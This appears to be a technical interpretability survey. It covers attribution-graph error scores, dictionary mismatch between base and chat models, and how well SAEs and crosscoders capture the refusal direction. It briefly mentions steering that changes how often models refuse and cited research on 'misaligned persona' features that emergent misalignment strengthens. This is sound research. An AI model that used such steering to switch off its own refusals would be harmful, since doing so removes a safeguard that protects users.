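Pruned nodes count as errors when researchers score the pruned graph, so a graph's score depends on how much they prune. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 at a pruning threshold of 95%, but 55 nodes and a score of 0.70 at the default of 80%. Scores are comparable only at the same threshold. A possible test for scattering is whether pruning lowers the score more on the prompt of interest than on ordinary prompts.

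### The replacement and completeness scores

Both scores start from the edge weights $A_{s \to t}$. Ameisen and colleagues take their absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1:

$$P_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

The entry $P_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. To include indirect routes, they add up paths of every length:

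$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

The influence of node $s$ on the output is $v_s = \sum_o \pi_o B_{os}$, where $\pi_o$ is the probability of output token $o$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the output tokens in the graph sum to 1. Only prompt tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that ends at prompt tokens:

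$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} v_s}{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} v_s + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} v_s}.$$

The completeness score looks only at direct inputs. If $\varepsilon_t = \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} P_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t v_t}.$$

The sum runs over features and output tokens, and an output token's own weight is $v_o = \pi_o$.

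For example, suppose the prompt feeds a chain of three features, the last of which feeds the output. The three features and the output each get a share $e$ of their input from errors and the rest from the node before them. A path traced back from the output reaches the prompt only if it avoids the errors at all four nodes, so $R = (1-e)^4$. Completeness is the average share of explained input across the four nodes, and that share is $1-e$ at each one, so $C = 1-e$.

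| Error share at each node | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Replacement falls faster because it multiplies the explained shares along a path, while completeness averages them. For small $e$, each percentage point of error lowers replacement by about four points and completeness by one. The difference is largest when the errors are concentrated at one node. If the first feature gets all its input from errors and the other three nodes get none, nothing can be traced back to the prompt and $R = 0$, but three of the four nodes are fully explained and $C = 0.75$. Completeness can therefore be misleadingly high for a researcher who wants to know which words triggered a refusal.

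Path length explains much of the difference in replacement score between types of transcoder. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT and per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. With these lengths, the chain formula gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual replacement scores. The match may be partly luck because the lengths come from a different prompt, but it shows that a lower replacement score doesn't always mean worse features.

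There is also no universal value for a good score. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a CLT training library, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, almost exactly the scores in the first row of the table. Neuronpedia uses the same names for somewhat different scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them as counting only influence through features that the user has grouped, so they also depend on how much grouping the user has done.

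Neither score can detect wrong credit. In the refusal example, the warning feature reduced the share of errors from 60% to 20%, so both scores would rise as the explanation became misleading. Scattering also raises the full graph's scores, which fall again only after pruning.

### A fact edited into the model

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited facts in Gemma 2 2B while keeping the same dictionary, a public CLT with 426,000 features. They edited layers 3 to 10 with MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by changing MLP weights, so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In each of 20 trials, they made one edit and drew attribution graphs before and after it for the edited prompt, for paraphrases of that prompt, and for neighbouring facts, which had a different subject but the same relation and the same original answer.

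On the edited prompts, the median replacement score dropped by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. Scores also dropped on paraphrases, but neither changed much on neighbouring facts. The CLT had therefore become worse only on the computation the edit had changed. Friedman and Song infer that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model, though they acknowledge that this inference rests on two summary scores.

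The replacement score fell five times as much as the completeness score. In the chain, it fell only about two and a half times as much when the error share rose from 0.1 to 0.2. One possible reason is that MEMIT writes to early layers at the subject of the sentence, where an error can cut many paths to the prompt while leaving the inputs of later nodes mostly explained.

There are also signs of scattering, in that one changed fact seems to weakly activate many features. Over a larger set of 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the graph after an edit had been inactive before it, while only 27.2% of the original features had become inactive. If both figures hold for a typical edit, the graph after the edit has about 13 times as many active features, since the surviving features make up 72.8% of the old graph and only 5.6% of the new one. Most of the changes were small, and only 14.0% of the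 features in the new graph increased by more than the 99th percentile of changes on neighbouring facts.

Friedman and Song also fine-tuned the CLT on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text, and the replacement score recovered very little. This was a weak test because they had decided to stop once the CLT's loss on other Wikipedia text matched its value before the edit. In all 20 trials, it did so at the first check, after 100 updates and 181,454 tokens. The early stop shows that the CLT's average loss on general text can match its earlier value while the replacement score on the edited prompt is still about 0.3 lower.

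This experiment is an example of model shift, because the weights changed while the prompt stayed the same. Tracing a chat with a web-trained dictionary is data shift, since only the text changes. The experiment shows that a mismatch can be confined to particular prompts and that the replacement score is more sensitive to it than the completeness score. The drop may differ in size for chats, because MEMIT can produce activations that natural text never would. The two graphs also explain different answers, Paris before the edit and Rome after it.

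A limited search found no study that measures the share of errors on both chat and web prompts with the same dictionary. Der and colleagues calculated both scores on 300 chat conversations, but they used SAEs trained on chats and did not compare the results with web text. Ameisen and colleagues' averages cover 260 prompts from pretraining-style text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) records the influence of error nodes in each graph, but uses it as one of many inputs to a classifier that detects mistakes in a model's reasoning. The paper also hypothesises that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate faulty reasoning. A dictionary that doesn't suit the prompt could fragment a graph in the same way even when the reasoning is sound.

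### What errors contain

A large error can have causes other than a missing feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the model's activations can predict and a nonlinear remainder. If the model represents a concept as a direction and the SAE has no feature for it, a linear function can measure how strongly the concept is present and multiply that by the direction, so the missing feature's contribution should fall mainly in the linear part. The nonlinear part may come largely from the SAE itself, for example from features that fire when they shouldn't.

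Two experiments support this distinction. In the first, the length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activations than the length of the other components, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. In the second, new SAEs were trained on each part of the error of a Gemma 2 SAE with 16,000 features, about 60 of which were active per token. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features.

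If this carries over to unfamiliar text, a mismatch caused by missing features should mainly increase the linear part of the error, while badly set thresholds could also increase the nonlinear part. Nobody seems to have tested this on a transcoder. The split would also be harder to interpret there, because the error is the difference between the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, which are both nonlinear functions of the MLP's input. A missing feature therefore might not be linearly predictable from that input. It would probably be better to predict the error from the MLP's output, which includes the missing feature's vector.

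### Separating mismatch from ordinary error

Every dictionary has some reconstruction error, even on its own training text, so large error nodes alone don't establish a mismatch. The simplest check is to calculate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at each layer and token of the prompt and compare it with the FVU on held-out training text. The first token and others with extreme norms need separate treatment. Some high values will also occur by chance. A 20-token prompt in a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B gives 520 values, and even if the prompt is no different from the training text, about 26 of them will fall in the top 5% of values for training text. Mismatch is more likely if the high values cluster at the relevant words, across several layers.

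An SAE's error can rise sharply on inputs of the wrong kind. Der and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared length of the activations, so always predicting zero would score 1. Their per-token SAE had an error of 0.162 on individual tokens but 0.355 on averages over whole turns. Their turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on individual tokens, which is worse than predicting zero. Going from web text to chats is surely a milder change, and its effect on error may be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

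A large error may have little effect on the output, so it makes sense to compare the influence of the error nodes as well. This comparison needs control prompts of the same length and format, because longer prompts have more nodes and possibly longer paths, and chat markers can add errors. It also helps if the model is about equally confident in its next token. Friedman and Song's neighbouring facts served as controls of this kind.

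| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless chat requests | Format, length, dictionary | The subject of the request matters |
| A request in chat format and as plain text | Wording, dictionary | The format matters, if the model gives the same answer to both |
| Two dictionaries with different seeds | Prompt, training text, size | Normal variation between training runs |
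| A web-trained and a chat-trained dictionary | Prompt, size, sparsity | The training text matters, if the difference exceeds that between seeds |

Swapping the dictionary is the most direct test of data shift because the prompt and the model stay the same. The test needs a second seed as a control, because many features change with the seed alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found this in three language models. Comparing error shares and checking whether the graph contains a particular step is therefore better than matching individual features.

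The researcher should also run both dictionaries on web prompts. Suppose the chat-trained dictionary scores 0.7 on chats and the web-trained one scores 0.5. If the scores are the same on web prompts, the chat-trained dictionary is probably just better overall. If the web-trained dictionary scores 0.7 there and the chat-trained one 0.5, the training text is the likely cause of the differences.

A step can also be missing because of the dictionary's architecture, like the chain of Copenhagen features that disappeared from the CLT graph. Comparing a web-trained CLT with a chat-trained per-layer transcoder would therefore mix the effect of architecture with the effect of the training text.

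If the wrong feature reproduces the output well, none of these error comparisons will reveal the mistake. The usual way to check a feature's role is to change its activation in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of switching the first one off. But they point out that such experiments almost automatically confirm direct edges, because the researcher adds or removes the same vector from which the edge was calculated. Suppressing the warning feature would weaken the refusal feature whether or not "warning" is the right description, so only the effects further along the path really test the graph.

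Changing the prompt may be more useful. If the graph traces the refusal to an exclamation mark, the researcher can remove the mark and, in a separate test, replace the explosive with something harmless. If only the second change stops the refusal, the graph probably attributes the refusal to the wrong words. Editing the prompt may also affect attention, which the graph holds fixed, so a single failed prediction doesn't prove that the dictionary caused the error.

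Another option is to check for unusual combinations of active features. Karmacharya and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the features active on an image with the average for the classifier's predicted class. They scored how well this separated familiar from unfamiliar images on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With a vision transformer, the score averaged 92.4 over eight sets of unfamiliar images but was only 72.6 on the hardest set. A version for language models would need a substitute for the class averages, perhaps averages over types of text, and would probably also be less reliable for prompts that differ only slightly from the training text.

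## Chat text, chat models and refusals

A researcher who traces a chat with a dictionary built for a base model faces two mismatches. A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further (fine-tuning it) on instructions and conversations. The dictionary was therefore trained on different text than the prompt (data shift) and on activations from a model with different weights than the traced one (model shift). Adding chats to the dictionary's training text reduces data shift, but reducing model shift requires training the dictionary on activations from the chat model. Almost all the evidence on how much each shift matters comes from SAEs.

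### Moving a dictionary to the chat model

In July 2024, researchers tested model shift on its own. For three pairs of base and chat models, they trained one SAE on each model's residual stream at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, and applied each SAE to the other model in the pair. The table gives the results on the chat models' activations, also on Pile text. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU. Added loss is the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

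| Chat model | SAE from the chat model | SAE from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 69.2% explained, 0.08 added loss | 60.9% explained, 0.10 added loss |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 76.1% explained, 0.43 added loss | 59.2% explained, 0.24 added loss |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat version | 79.1% explained, 0.06 added loss | −1,499% explained, 6.99 added loss |

The base SAE did nearly as well as the chat SAE on loss for Mistral and better for Qwen, and the researchers concluded that SAEs usually transfer. But the base SAEs were clearly worse on explained variance, by 8 percentage points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. In circuit tracing, explained variance matters as well as loss, because unexplained variance goes into error nodes.

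On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE's squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations, so always predicting the mean would have been far more accurate. This model's base and chat weights differ unusually much, which probably explains the failure. A later test of models fine-tuned for particular tasks fits this explanation. The activations of a mathematics version of Mistral 7B were close to the base model's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and the base SAE still worked reasonably well. For a Python version of Gemma 2B, the similarity was only 0.67, and the base SAE performed much worse.

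The figures in the table exclude tokens with extreme norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly start-of-text markers, newlines or other tokens near the beginning. With these tokens included, the base SAE's explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral's chat model, and to −160% on Qwen's. Fine-tuning the Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised its explained variance to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The fine-tuning text still came from the Pile, so the SAE adapted to the change of model without training on any chats.

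The researchers also tested the SAEs on chats. They had the chat model answer about 50 instructions and measured the requests and the answers separately. One can estimate the two shifts from their figures. The drop in the chat SAE's explained variance between the Pile and chats estimates the effect of text, and the further drop when the base SAE replaces the chat SAE estimates the effect of weights.

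| Tokens | Drop from changing the text | Further drop from changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, requests | 6.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Mistral, answers | 14.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen, requests | 9.0 points | 11.8 points |
| Qwen, answers | 9.5 points | 9.6 points |

Neither shift is consistently larger. The table is only a rough guide, because fifty instructions are a small sample and the variance to be explained differs between kinds of text. Still, it suggests that a dictionary's fit can differ considerably between a request and its answer.

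### A larger comparison

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the two shifts on six pairs of models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on each base model at three depths, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned dataset of mostly web text. They then measured the FVU on the base model with SlimPajama, on the base model with real chats, and on the chat model with the same kind of chats.

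Going from web text to chats raised the FVU by about 5%, and going from base to chat weights added another 2–3%. Galichin and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The difference matters because an increase of 7–8 percentage points would raise an FVU of 0.20 to about 0.275, while a relative increase of 7–8% would raise it only to about 0.215. Percentage points seem more likely, since the paper's plot shows the absolute FVU on a scale from 0 to 0.35 and the text adds the two increases together, although relative increases this small would add up in nearly the same way.

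They also trained SAEs on the chat models with chat text, and the transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than these. With equal training the gap would probably be a little larger, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as many training tokens.

Neither change made much difference for the Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the base versions had already been trained on a lot of conversation data. That would explain why the chat weights mattered little, but it explains the small effect of chat text less directly, because the Qwen dictionaries were trained on the same SlimPajama text as the others. Perhaps a model pretrained on many chats represents them with more of the features it uses for web text.

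These averages are fairly reassuring. A base dictionary loses some accuracy on chats, and much of the loss can come from the text. But an average over all tokens of a chat mostly reflects ordinary words, and a researcher tracing a refusal needs particular features at a few tokens.

### The refusal direction as a test

To check whether a dictionary covers refusals, researchers need to know what it should find. The refusal direction gives them a target. They run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the last token before the answer, and subtract the averages:

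$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Earlier work found that this single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Anything both sets of requests share, such as the format, cancels out in the subtraction.

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers and the fixed words and newlines around them are called control tokens (some papers call them template tokens), and the last token before the answer is usually one of them. Control tokens are the same in every conversation, so if the activations at a given control token differ between conversations, the difference must come from what the model has computed from the request.

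An SAE's version of the refusal direction is easy to calculate. If $\bar{z}_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder vector, then

$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_j .$$

The decoder's constant term cancels too. The coefficient in brackets shows how much each feature contributes. With a suitable dictionary, a few features with large coefficients should be enough to approximate $r$, and a person should be able to recognise what those features represent.

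### Web text against chats

In November 2024, researchers applied this test to Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on layer 13 of 24, each with 32,768 features and each on 400 million tokens. The only difference was the dataset: one SAE was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with various chat models. The researchers put each Pile passage into Qwen's chat template as a user instruction, so both SAEs saw the control tokens during training.

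| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE did about 6 points better on its own kind of text. On chats, the Pile SAE explained less even though it used more features per token. The gap is moderate, and someone who saw only these figures might well decide the Pile SAE was good enough.

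The result was very different for the refusal direction. Using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the researchers ranked each SAE's features by coefficient size, took the top $k$, and found the weighted sum of their decoder vectors closest to the true direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the direction better than a single LMSYS SAE feature did.

A small average gap can hide a failure like this because the refusal direction matters at so few tokens. Suppose that it is present at a share $q$ of the tokens in a collection of chats and accounts for a share $s$ of the variance there. If an SAE misses it completely, and the variance at those tokens is otherwise typical, the overall explained variance falls by only

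$$q \times s .$$

If $q$ is one token in 1,000 and $s$ is 20%, the drop is 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. If the LMSYS SAE had lost the refusal direction entirely, its explained variance would have fallen only from 81.16% to 81.14%. The researchers measured these averages on about 41,000 tokens, too few to detect a difference that small. The 6-point gap must therefore come mostly from other chat content that the Pile lacks, and its size doesn't indicate whether the dictionary also misses refusals.

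The same arithmetic applies to Feature Drift's 5% increase. A dictionary could lack refusal features with an increase of 1% or have them with an increase of 10%.

### The features each dictionary found

The researchers looked up the passages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that most strongly activated the top three features of each SAE. A positive coefficient means the feature was more active on harmful requests.

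| SAE | Coefficient | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.55 | Control tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | −0.79 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| The Pile | 1.18 | Control tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's answer |
| The Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
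| The Pile | −0.84 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The top LMSYS features show fairly clearly that the user has finished a harmful request and that a refusal comes next. A reader could hardly guess from the Pile features that refusal was involved. The chemistry feature could even mislead the reader, because it would look like a sensible finding if the request were about explosives.

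The Pile SAE did have a feature related to harm, but it fires on individual words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers interpret it as a general feature for references to harm, whereas the best LMSYS feature seems to represent the end of a harmful request. The frequency argument predicts that the Pile SAE would learn the coarser feature, since text about bombs is fairly common on the web and requests for help making one are much rarer. The researchers give the same explanation, though they describe their inspection of the features as shallow.

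The chat template alone was evidently not enough to produce refusal features, since both SAEs were trained with it. A dictionary trained on plain web text without any template would probably do even worse, because its training data would contain no control tokens. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without the model's answers, also beat the Pile SAE at reconstructing the refusal direction. It used about 100 million tokens, a quarter as much text as the Pile SAE. This result makes sense for this test, because the direction comes from the end of the request. Tracing a later word of a refusal might well require features that form only in training on answers.

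### Chat text or chat weights

To separate data shift from model shift, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the same tokens and settings. That gave four SAEs, one for each combination of model weights (base or chat) and training text (web or chat). They tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, and one of its features was closer to the direction than any feature in the other SAE. For refusals, the training text therefore mattered more than the model's weights. The result also means that the base model, when it reads a harmful request in chat format, already represents something close to what the chat model uses to refuse.

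This result may not hold for other models. If the base version of Qwen1.5 was trained on as much conversation as Galichin and colleagues believe Qwen2.5 was, its base and chat versions would process chats in unusually similar ways, and model shift would look smaller than it is in other models. The refusal experiment covered only one layer of one very small model. The researchers trained each SAE only once, so some of the difference could be chance, although a gap of more than 32 features to one is large. They also used the older kind of SAE, which penalizes the sum of activations, and did not try wider dictionaries, which might have captured the missing features without changing the training text.

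### Refusal features in a web-trained dictionary

Galichin and colleagues also looked for refusal in one of their own web-trained dictionaries, with a more favourable result. They used the middle-layer SAE of the base model Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many features as the Qwen SAEs and was trained on five times as much text. They ran harmful and harmless requests through both the base and the chat model and, for each model, picked the features whose activation rose most on harmful requests. They then approximated the chat model's refusal direction by combining these features' decoder vectors, using only positive weights.

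| Features used | Cosine with refusal direction, features picked on the chat model | Cosine, features picked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features reproduce about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, since that share is the square of the cosine ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). This is far more than chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would cover about $64/2304 \approx 3\%$ on average, or less with positive weights only.

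In both the Qwen and the Gemma study, steering the model by adding such directions to its activations or removing them changed how often it refused. On Gemma, features picked on the chat model had much more effect than those picked on the base model. The web-trained dictionary therefore contains features that causally affect refusal, even though they reproduce only part of the direction.

The results on Qwen and Gemma are compatible. In both, a web-trained dictionary spread the refusal direction over dozens of features, and no single feature came close to matching it. The Qwen study shows that a chat-trained dictionary can do much better. Galichin and colleagues did not compare web-trained and chat-trained dictionaries for refusal, so nobody knows whether a chat-trained SAE for Gemma would have needed 64 features or two. The numbers from the two models are not directly comparable, because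 the Qwen study ranked features by the absolute size of their coefficients and allowed negative weights.

For someone reading an attribution graph, 64 weak features are not much better than none, because pruning would probably remove most of them. A causal effect of the whole set shows that the information is somewhere in the dictionary but does not help the reader find it.

The refusal direction is also a narrower test than it seems, because the directions for different kinds of refusal can differ. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. On Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity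 of 0.92. But the direction for general safety refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests.

Using SAEs trained on the chat models, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of features for particular subjects and styles. A dictionary that reconstructs the usual refusal direction well may contain only the core. The tail features occur less often, so by the frequency argument they would be the first to be missing. A researcher would need them to explain why a model refused a particular request in a particular way.

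### Old features or new ones

Whether a dictionary trained on a base model can be enough for a chat model depends on what fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning might only teach the model to use its existing features in new situations, in which case a dictionary trained on the base model with suitable text would work. Or it might create new features, which no dictionary trained on the base model could contain.

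Galichin and colleagues argue for reuse, which they call feature drift. Their main evidence comes from running the base and chat models on identical web text and keeping only tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on the layer. For each pair they calculated an explained ratio,

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}.$$

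This ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. This suggests that the base SAE can work on chat models even where the activations have changed. The two models also activated different features on the same token. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one of them, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features on a token, they would share 18 to 67 of them.

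Their refusal study supports the same conclusion. Only 5 of the 64 features picked on the chat model were also among the 64 picked on the base model. On this interpretation, fine-tuning connected harmful requests to features that had previously served other purposes. But part of the difference might come from the prompts. The chat model received the requests in its template, while the base model, which has no template, received them as plain text. The two sets of features therefore come from different final tokens and formats as well as different weights.

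OpenAI's work on a much larger model also supports reuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o with documents from the pretraining distribution, and applied it to chats with versions that had been trained further. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary, the paper found features for a "misaligned persona" that were already in the base model and grew stronger when the model was fine-tuned on harmful content. The SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many tokens as the Qwen SAEs were trained on. A web-trained SAE of that size may contain many features that smaller ones lack.

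The evidence for new features comes mainly from crosscoders. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at the same time. It reads the activations of the base and the chat model at the same token and computes one activation $f_j$ for each feature, but it gives the feature two decoder vectors, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

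If a feature's base vector has a length near zero and its chat vector does not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these chat-only features were artefacts. The original crosscoder penalises the lengths of both decoder vectors. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink the base vector to zero even though the base model has the concept, and the concept's contribution ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also use one feature for a concept in the chat model and different features for the same concept in the base model, since the penalty is the same as for a single shared feature.

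To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and asked how much of it they could find in the base model after all. They looked for the factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is either the base model's reconstruction or its error at token $i$, and compared the result with the same factor for the chat model. A low ratio means that the base model really lacks the feature at those tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. When they trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length, most of the chat-only features passed.

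The surviving features have recognisable meanings. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and others on false claims by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the surviving features fire mainly on control tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Activations at control tokens also account for much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at control tokens only, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model. This brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they had compared did.

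A crosscoder would learn features that look new even if fine-tuning only reused old ones, so these results need not contradict the case for reuse. Suppose that both models represent danger with a direction $d$, which is active on news reports about explosions. After fine-tuning, the chat model also activates $d$ at the control token that follows a harmful request, but the base model does not. The crosscoder's ordinary danger feature cannot describe this token, because it has only one activation for both models. Firing would wrongly add $d$ to the base model's reconstruction, but without it $d$ would be missing from the chat model's. The crosscoder can fix this with a second feature that has the same chat vector and a base vector of zero, and this feature counts as chat-only even though the direction is old. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out this property of crosscoders in *What We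 Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*.

The test with $\beta$ does not detect it either. Tokens where $f_j$ is zero do not affect the best $\beta$, so the base model could often use the same direction on other text and the feature would still pass. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell new features from old ones with changed activation patterns.

A crosscoder article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, gives another reason not to read too much into the number of chat-only features. It reports that the two models being compared had similar numbers of exclusive features. The interpretable ones also fired in similar contexts, including chatbot behaviour when the comparison was between a base and an assistant model. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, one would expect the chat model to have more exclusive features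 about being a chatbot than the base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) modifies the design by reserving some features for each model in advance. This isolates exclusive features better, but such a feature could still be an old direction in a new place.

A fixed SAE has the opposite bias. It learned all its features from the base model, so it can only represent the chat model as a new mixture of old features. If fine-tuning created a new direction that partly overlapped with several old ones, the SAE would activate those and reconstruct part of it. The explained ratio would fall below 1 and different features would be active, as Galichin and colleagues observed. The same limit applies to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which passes successive checkpoints of a model through one SAE and records how each feature's average activation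 changes. This works well for measuring changes in the use of known features, but a new feature could appear only as reconstruction error or as unexplained changes in old ones.

Crosscoders tend to show novelty, and fixed SAEs tend to show reuse. The best evidence for choosing between these explanations is probably the SAE trained on the base version of Qwen with chat text. If refusal depended on a direction that the base model lacked, this SAE should not have had a feature close to it, but it did. Reuse is therefore the more likely explanation for refusal, at least in a base model that may have been trained on many chats. For other behaviours the question remains open. The three quarters of Gemma's refusal direction that 64 base features did not capture could contain something new, or old features that the dictionary never learned.

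Reuse would let a researcher who has only a base-model dictionary improve it with chat text instead of training a new one on the chat model. But reuse would not make a web-trained dictionary safe for tracing chats, because the dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that the base model has.

### What would have to hold for transcoders

None of these refusal experiments used a transcoder. The argument about frequency applies to transcoders too, but the refusal direction lies in the residual stream, and a transcoder sees only what its own MLP writes there. The refusal direction at layer $\ell$ is a sum of contributions from the layers before it:

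$$r^{\ell} = \sum_{i<\ell} \left( r_{\text{attention}}^{\,i} + r_{\text{MLP}}^{\,i} \right).$$

The token's own contribution cancels, since it is the same control token in every prompt. The Qwen result carries over to transcoders only if MLPs write a substantial part of this sum at the control tokens. If attention heads copy most of it from the harmful words in the request, the important transcoder features are those that fire on these words. A web-trained transcoder might handle such words fairly well, since even the Pile SAE had a feature for words such as "bomb". Researchers could check this by measuring each MLP's contribution to the refusal direction and how much of it the transcoder reproduces.

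Model shift is likely to be a bigger problem for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE has to return its input, and fine-tuning does not change that task. A transcoder has to imitate an MLP, and fine-tuning changes the MLP. If $T$ is a transcoder trained on the base model, its error on an input $x$ in the chat model is

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - T(x) = \left[\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - T(x)\right] + \left[\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\right].$$

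The first bracket is the transcoder's ordinary error, including any error from data shift. The second is the change that fine-tuning made to the MLP, and it remains even if $T$ matches the base MLP perfectly. The success of base SAEs on chat models shows only that the same features can still describe the activations of both models, not that the second bracket is small.

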